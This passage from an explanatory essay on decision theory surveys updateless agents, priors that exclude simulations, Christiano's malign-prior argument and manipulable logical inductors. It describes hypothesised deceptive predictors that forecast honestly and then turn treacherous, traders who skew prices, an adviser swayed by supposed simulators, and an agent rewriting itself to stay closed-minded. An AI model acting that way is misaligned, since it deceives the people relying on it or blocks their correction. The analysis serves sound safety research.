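The fallback causes similar trouble in the problems that started the debate. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, paying Omega leaves the tails hypothesis worse off than the fallback does, so there is no deal and the agent refuses even a single counterfactual mugging. If they belong to one hypothesis, the agent averages over them and pays. The trouble is worse with Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward ordinary updating. The fallback is already the best outcome under that hypothesis, which rules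 out any policy of paying on Earth, however small the hypothesis's probability. In 2024 Demski asked whether a fair prior could give less to hypotheses that require influence over so many other worlds. The later proposal doesn't seem to achieve this.

### Using everything the agent knows now

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth (2025) doubts that updatelessness is a sound ideal. Bayesians argue for consistency, first among an agent's beliefs and then between its earlier and later beliefs, but consistency with a bad prior is worth little. An ordinary Bayesian can usually hope that evidence will bring reasonable priors into agreement, but an updateless agent gives up that hope, because it acts on its prior even after evidence has corrected its beliefs.

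Updateless agents also have to decide how early a point to reason from, and the researchers Wyeth asked disagreed about this. Other agents may reason about an agent's code before deciding whether to create it, so the purest updateless agent would honour commitments from before it existed. Reasoning from that point, it would know nothing about the universe except what pure reason could provide.

In Wyeth's view, extending this to logic makes things worse, since an agent could then follow "a stupid strategy forever" because of one early mathematical mistake. In the repeated bet on a digit, for example, suppose an agent has calculated that the digit is even but thinks there is a 2% chance of a slip. By the arithmetic given earlier, paying is then worth $102 a week. If the agent freezes its prior at that point, it will hand over $100 every week for ever, even after it has checked the calculation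 and found no slip. If it had frozen its prior a little later, when it thought the chance of a slip was 0.1%, it would never have paid.

Wyeth prefers an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and uses everything it currently knows to choose commitments for the future. Researchers call the result Son of EDT. Such an agent should do well in any bet like Omega's that it foresaw, which Wyeth thinks is all we can reasonably ask. It can also use whatever mathematics it has learned before each commitment. In the repeated bet, it would pay if it had foreseen the game before the toss, and refuse if it first heard of the game afterwards.

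If this agent can rewrite itself from the moment it is switched on, it may commit itself while it still knows almost nothing, which brings back the original problem. Wyeth suggests not letting a new agent modify itself, or finding a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is clever enough to judge them. Nobody has written such a prior. Since evidential decision theory gives the agent reason to replace that theory, the agent may also end up with a patchwork of rules that is hard to understand.

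One commenter replied to Wyeth that the ignorant early self and the informed present self are better thought of as two agents that cooperate. The present self decides which early selves to listen to on which topics. It might defer to an early self about a coin toss, because that lets it cooperate with the version of itself that saw heads, but ignore the same early self about lizards. The commenter had no formal version that seemed satisfactory.

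## A prior that rules out simulations and very large worlds

An updateless agent makes sacrifices for lizards because its prior gives them some weight. Its designer could try to prevent these sacrifices by setting that weight to zero. The most tempting hypotheses to exclude are that the agent is in a simulation, and that the world is large enough to contain powerful beings who care what the agent does.

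Acausal trade, as the EA Forum defines it, is a speculative form of cooperation between two agents that can't affect or communicate with each other. Each benefits by predicting what the other wants and doing it. According to LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, each agent must give some probability to the existence of a suitable partner. An agent that is certain no such partner exists will never trade, so nobody can influence it this way.

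In *Probable environment hacking* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a more specific danger. A distant superintelligence could run so many copies of an AI that the AI would conclude it was probably one of them. Suppose the AI is meant to do what its programmers want, and identifies them as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If it thinks it is in a simulation, it will conclude that the superintelligence causes the keystrokes, and try to do what the superintelligence wants. This can happen without the superintelligence ever reaching our world, because the AI is acting on its own beliefs about where it is. Yudkowsky suggests trying to keep any AI that isn't fully autonomous from thinking about distant superintelligences at all.

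Ruling out simulations and very large worlds has drawbacks. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Nick Bostrom says human civilization most likely exists within a cosmos dominated by more powerful beings, and he recommends humility towards them. People might also want an AI to worry that it is in a simulation. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* discusses using simulation arguments to persuade a hostile AI not to kill us, an idea it traces to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson. Those arguments wouldn't persuade an AI that was certain it wasn't simulated.

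### Reasoners inside short programs

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that anyone who relied on Solomonoff's universal prior might be taking advice from beings inside its programs. Mark Xu (2020) sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, starting with an invented programming language that works like Python, except that every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. A program that prints "Hello, world!" takes 67 characters if written directly, but 66 if the programmer puts ordinary Python in quotation marks and runs it with the command "exec". The saving is much larger for longer programs, so the shortest way to do almost anything is to run ordinary Python this way.

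Christiano's argument is that the shortest way to predict our observations might similarly go through another universe:

1. A short program can run a whole universe, because the universal prior penalises length but not running time. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off, take only a few bytes.
2. Some of these universes produce intelligent beings with goals, since evolution is a simple process that could happen in many of them.
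3. The beings work out that a program which runs their universe and reads off one easily specified part of it has some weight in the universal prior. They take control of that part.
4. They look for other worlds where somebody is using the universal prior to make an important decision. They work out what that person's sensors will record and write it out correctly, so their program survives conditioning.
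5. When the decision arrives, they change the forecast to get the result they want.

Such a program outweighs one that just describes our world if it saves more bits in picking out a sensor than it needs to describe the beings' own universe. To use invented figures, suppose our physics takes 400 bits to describe, and picking out one sensor from everywhere in our universe takes another 300. The direct program is then 700 bits long. The other program needs 100 bits for the beings' universe and the same 400 for our physics. But the beings care only about sensors that feed important decisions, and picking out one of those takes 150 bits. Their program is therefore 650 bits long and has 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the direct one.

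The beings win if describing their universe takes fewer bits than they save in finding the sensor. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours any particular group of beings, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, the beings gain a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², or 30 to 40 bits. Xu also estimates that the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a rule for reading the output take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Those two savings don't seem to be enough, so the argument works only if the beings also save bits by ignoring stars, dust clouds and other places where nobody makes decisions.

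### Whether they could do it

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then turns treacherous need not be longer than one that just predicts correctly. The program only has to specify a universe in which the beings evolve, and the treachery follows from their goals.

The beings might also cancel each other out, since different civilizations would push a decision in different directions. But a program's weight falls so fast with its length that one simple universe might dominate. If a hundred universes were equally influential, each could choose to interfere in only 1% of cases and have all the influence in those.

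A more serious worry is that the universal prior ignores running time, but the beings would have to predict us with computers they could have used for something else. Xu replies that they could share the computation across many worlds, and that a universe with a great deal of computing power might need little of it to model simpler ones. Predicting us would be harder if our decisions depended on precise historical details. Xu therefore considers letting such details determine which universal machine we use, so that no civilization could easily tell whether our version of the prior favoured it.

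Cole Wyeth lists further obstacles in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The beings have to evolve fairly early, because it can take many bits to specify a very late moment in their history, a point Wyeth credits to Demski. They also have to care a lot about other universes. No computable universe can contain anyone who uses the exact universal prior, so beings in such a universe can only study people who use an approximation, and the argument may not apply to those people.

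John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a review under Xu's post. In any computable world, a forecaster using the universal prior eventually predicts as well as the best program, so with enough data the beings must either predict honestly or lose their influence. He points out that this guarantee fails if the world contains the forecaster or reacts to its forecasts, but he sees this as a general problem with agents that are part of their world.

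Christiano replied that the beings could predict honestly until a decision whose outcome nobody could check in time, and that one false forecast might then be enough. But he thought the problem was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because it arises only when a forecaster is much weaker than the agents among its own hypotheses, and designers should avoid building such a forecaster anyway.

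### Whether it is a mistake to believe them

If the universal prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, perhaps we should believe it. Wyeth used to think so, on the grounds that a forecaster who takes a well-supported hypothesis seriously is reasoning correctly and isn't the victim of an attack.

Wyeth partly changed position after talking to several researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but the universal prior doesn't include this fact. Under that prior, the observations could have come from the inside of a star, so it is surprising to find that they come from a robot on an inhabited planet. The existence of beings who care only about decision-makers would explain this well. Wyeth compares this to arguing that God must exist because otherwise you would be very unlikely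 to be a thinking person and not a rock.

Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar point with a story in another review under Xu's post. You wake in a chalk circle, and seven wizards tell you they have summoned you to save their world. You soon understand its laws, and being in a simulation wouldn't explain them particularly well. But it would explain why you are the one in the circle and not a milkmaid in some village, because simulators would be interested in the being in the circle. Kosoy concludes that the details of Solomonoff's prior hardly matter, because any powerful reasoner is at risk if it prefers simple explanations and treats its own observations as the thing to be explained.

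Kosoy's remedy is to remove the advantage by using hypotheses that describe only the physical world and don't have to specify whose observations they predict. The simulators would then save far fewer bits. Christiano doubted that this would be enough.

Even in the revised view, Wyeth's best guess is that the universal prior is not malign in practice. An agent that keeps seeing important moments pass without interference should gradually stop expecting any, though this could take many years.

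### Limits on length and running time

A commenter under Wyeth's post prefers a computable version of Solomonoff's method that gives equal weight to every program up to some length that finishes within some number of steps. Its total error, in bits, is at most roughly the length of the best efficient program.

Another commenter replied that this bound still allows a lot of treachery. If the best honest program is 10,000 bits long, the bound allows about 10,000 bits of error. Giving the truth a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of error, so a program could do this about a thousand times and stay within the bound. It could do so only when the prediction matters. The time limit would also exclude a full simulation of our universe, which is very slow to compute. The method would then have to rely on whatever fast program happened to predict well, and that program might be a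 reasoner with its own goals.

A gentler option is the speed prior, which penalises a program by one extra bit each time its running time doubles, and so penalises programs that have to run a universe until life evolves. Jessica Taylor, in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, doubts that it will help, because a short, fast program could work out what simulators would probably do without simulating them. A commenter asks how such a program could know what the simulators would want without simulating them. This is a strong objection if the program must predict exact bits, but a rough idea of what most simulators want might be enough to bias a decision.

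### The same exclusion in four designs

Suppose a designer still wants the agent to be certain that it is not in a simulation. How long that certainty lasts depends on how the designer builds it in. The table combines general theorems with inferences about this case.

| Design | Does the zero last? | What could undo it? | Would the agent want it undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weight, with ordinary conditioning | Yes (proved) | A change to the prior, but no evidence (proved) | No (inferred) |
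| An axiom | Yes, if the axioms are consistent (proved) | Removing the axiom (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| A starting price of zero in a logical inductor | No, unless the axioms refute the hypothesis (proved) | Traders buying at low prices (proved) | Unclear early on (inferred) |
| A prior open to revision on reflection | Only while the agent accepts the reason for it (by definition) | Better principles for choosing priors (by definition) | Not by its current probabilities (inferred) |

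Yudkowsky's suggestion is weaker than any of these. An AI that has never thought about simulators has no opinion about them, but it can form one as soon as somebody mentions them, just as a physicist can when first hearing of general relativity.

If an agent's prior gives zero probability to being in a simulation, Bayes' theorem keeps it at zero whatever the agent observes. The agent also wouldn't want to change it. Suppose its designer offers a safeguard that makes the agent reconsider whether it is in a simulation if a voice from the sky ever predicts 100 coin tosses correctly. The agent wouldn't pay a cent for this, because it is sure that reconsidering could never reveal a truth it had missed and thinks it might lead to serious mistakes. As the previous section explained, an agent generally rates its own probabilities best, which here makes the exclusion very hard to undo. If the designer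 is right about simulations, that is the purpose of setting the probability to zero.

The agent could instead reason from a list of axioms that includes "I am not in a simulation". As with Demski's random theories, this exclusion gets stronger as the agent thinks longer, because the agent finds more claims that would imply a simulation and stops giving them weight.

The agent's axioms could contradict each other. Suppose the agent also adds reports of its observations to its axioms, and has another axiom that only a simulator could predict 100 coin tosses. If it then hears the voice, it can prove both that it is in a simulation and that it isn't, so it can no longer use its axioms to tell what is true. Somebody would have to decide which axiom to give up.

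The designer of a logical inductor could set the first price of "I am in a simulation" to zero. If the axioms don't settle the question, traders can then buy shares in the sentence for almost nothing, and each share would pay a dollar if the sentence were true. If the price stayed at zero, traders could build up unlimited possible winnings at a limited cost, which a logical inductor must not allow. The price therefore settles above zero, a property called non-dogmatism. The theorem doesn't specify when the price will rise or how far, and the final price could be tiny.

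The designer could hold the price at zero permanently, but the market would no longer be a logical inductor. Freezing every price has the same result. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* constructs a trader that can make unlimited gains against any fixed set of prices, including the ones a logical inductor converges to.

Since a logical inductor comes to trust its later prices over its earlier ones, the agent should eventually welcome the change. But that trust is guaranteed only in the long run, so an agent that could rewrite itself on the first day, when the price was still zero, might fix the price at zero permanently.

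Even if the hypothesis's price rises, the rise may not be justified. In a comment on Benson-Tilsen's post, Christiano worries that some traders may have goals of their own and predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the market. So at any finite time, we might have good reason not to trust a logical inductor, even if it has run for more than long enough to learn every logical fact we know.

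For example, suppose a trader has made $1,000 from honest bets. Just before the agent makes an important decision, the trader spends $100 pushing the price of "I am in a simulation" from 0 to 30%. Other traders could push the price back down, but only if they have the money and notice in time. The first trader may lose its $100 only after the agent has decided, or never, if nothing settles the question. A trader could also hold down the price of a hypothesis that deserves a higher one. The agent can't tell from the price alone whether traders have found a good argument or somebody is manipulating the market.

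**A prior open to revision.** Suppose the agent can revise its prior as *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes. It has already considered simulations, so only reflection on how to set priors can lead it to give them a nonzero probability. For instance, it might have excluded them because it believed that no program could have experiences, and later decide that this was a bad reason.

An agent that is certain it isn't simulated would regard any later doubt as an error, so it has a motive to prevent that doubt and might choose to become closed-minded. Other agents might also gain by raising the doubt, as the predictor did with Alice in the game of Chicken. So this design lets the agent correct its designer's mistake, but it also gives simulators, or people pretending to speak for them, a way to influence the agent.

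### What counts as a simulation

All four designs assume the designer can state the exclusion correctly. Deleting programs leaves equivalent ones behind, and Rice's theorem rules out a perfect filter based on what programs do. "Simulation" is also hard to define. Taylor imagines aliens who use some of their many galaxies to build real planets that look just like Earth, with hidden machines that control what people there observe. Nobody on these "zoo" planets is in a simulation, but if zoos outnumber natural Earths, a forecaster has the same reason as before to expect interference.

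An agent that excludes only simulations may come to believe it is in a zoo. Suppose it gives simulations probability zero and zoos a probability of one in a trillion, and the voice from the sky then correctly predicts 100 coin tosses. The chance of doing so by luck is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If zookeepers could easily arrange it, a zoo is now about 10¹⁸ times as probable as luck. The agent still gives simulations probability zero, but it may do whatever it thinks the zookeepers want, which could be the same thing simulators would have wanted.

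The designer might therefore exclude every world large enough to contain zoos. But astronomers already observe a huge number of galaxies. An agent with this prior would have to explain away telescope observations, and would probably be wrong about much of ordinary astronomy.

It may be better to weight each possibility by how much is at stake, as David Matolcsi suggests in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). Suppose there are a million simulated copies of an agent for every real one, but the real one's decision affects a billion times as much as each copy's. Then the real case counts a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together, so the agent should act as if it were real, even if it believes that it is almost certainly simulated.

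This approach requires the agent to know what matters. Taylor noted that if the agent had the wrong measure of importance, aliens could give their zoos whatever scored highly on it. Kosoy replied that an agent with the right goals wouldn't need a separate measure, but that the problem would then be how the agent learns its goals. If it learned them by watching a human teacher, aliens could interfere with its beliefs about the teacher.

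### Advisers and successors

An agent can also act on a hypothesis that its own prior rules out, because somebody else believes it. Matolcsi imagines humans asking a superintelligent adviser whether to fight neighbouring aliens or give in to their demands. The adviser must predict which choice the president will approve of ten years later. By ordinary reasoning, the humans would win and the president would be glad they had fought.

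But the adviser decides that it is probably in a simulation that takes little computing power, contains only the adviser, and was set up to influence advisers like it. It also concludes that most simulators probably have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. Such simulators would show it a satisfied president only if it had recommended giving in, so it predicts that giving in will win approval. A farmer from the border objects that nobody would bother to simulate a poor farmer in such detail. The adviser agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but thinks that he probably doesn't, since the simulation would contain only the adviser.

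An agent that assigns zero probability to simulations could follow this advice without ever raising that probability, because the adviser's answer is only a forecast of what the president will think. If the agent knew how the adviser reasoned, it could ask for a forecast that assumed neither of them was in a simulation. But it would then have to define "simulation" for the adviser, who might switch to reasoning about zoos instead.

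Successors pose a similar problem. An agent that writes its own successor will probably copy the zero, but it may instead choose one that somebody else trained, whose beliefs it can't easily read. Suppose this successor gives simulations a probability of one in a trillion and acts exactly as the agent would unless it hears a voice predict 100 coin tosses. The agent is almost certain that this will never happen, so it won't pay even a dollar to find out whether the successor shares its zero.
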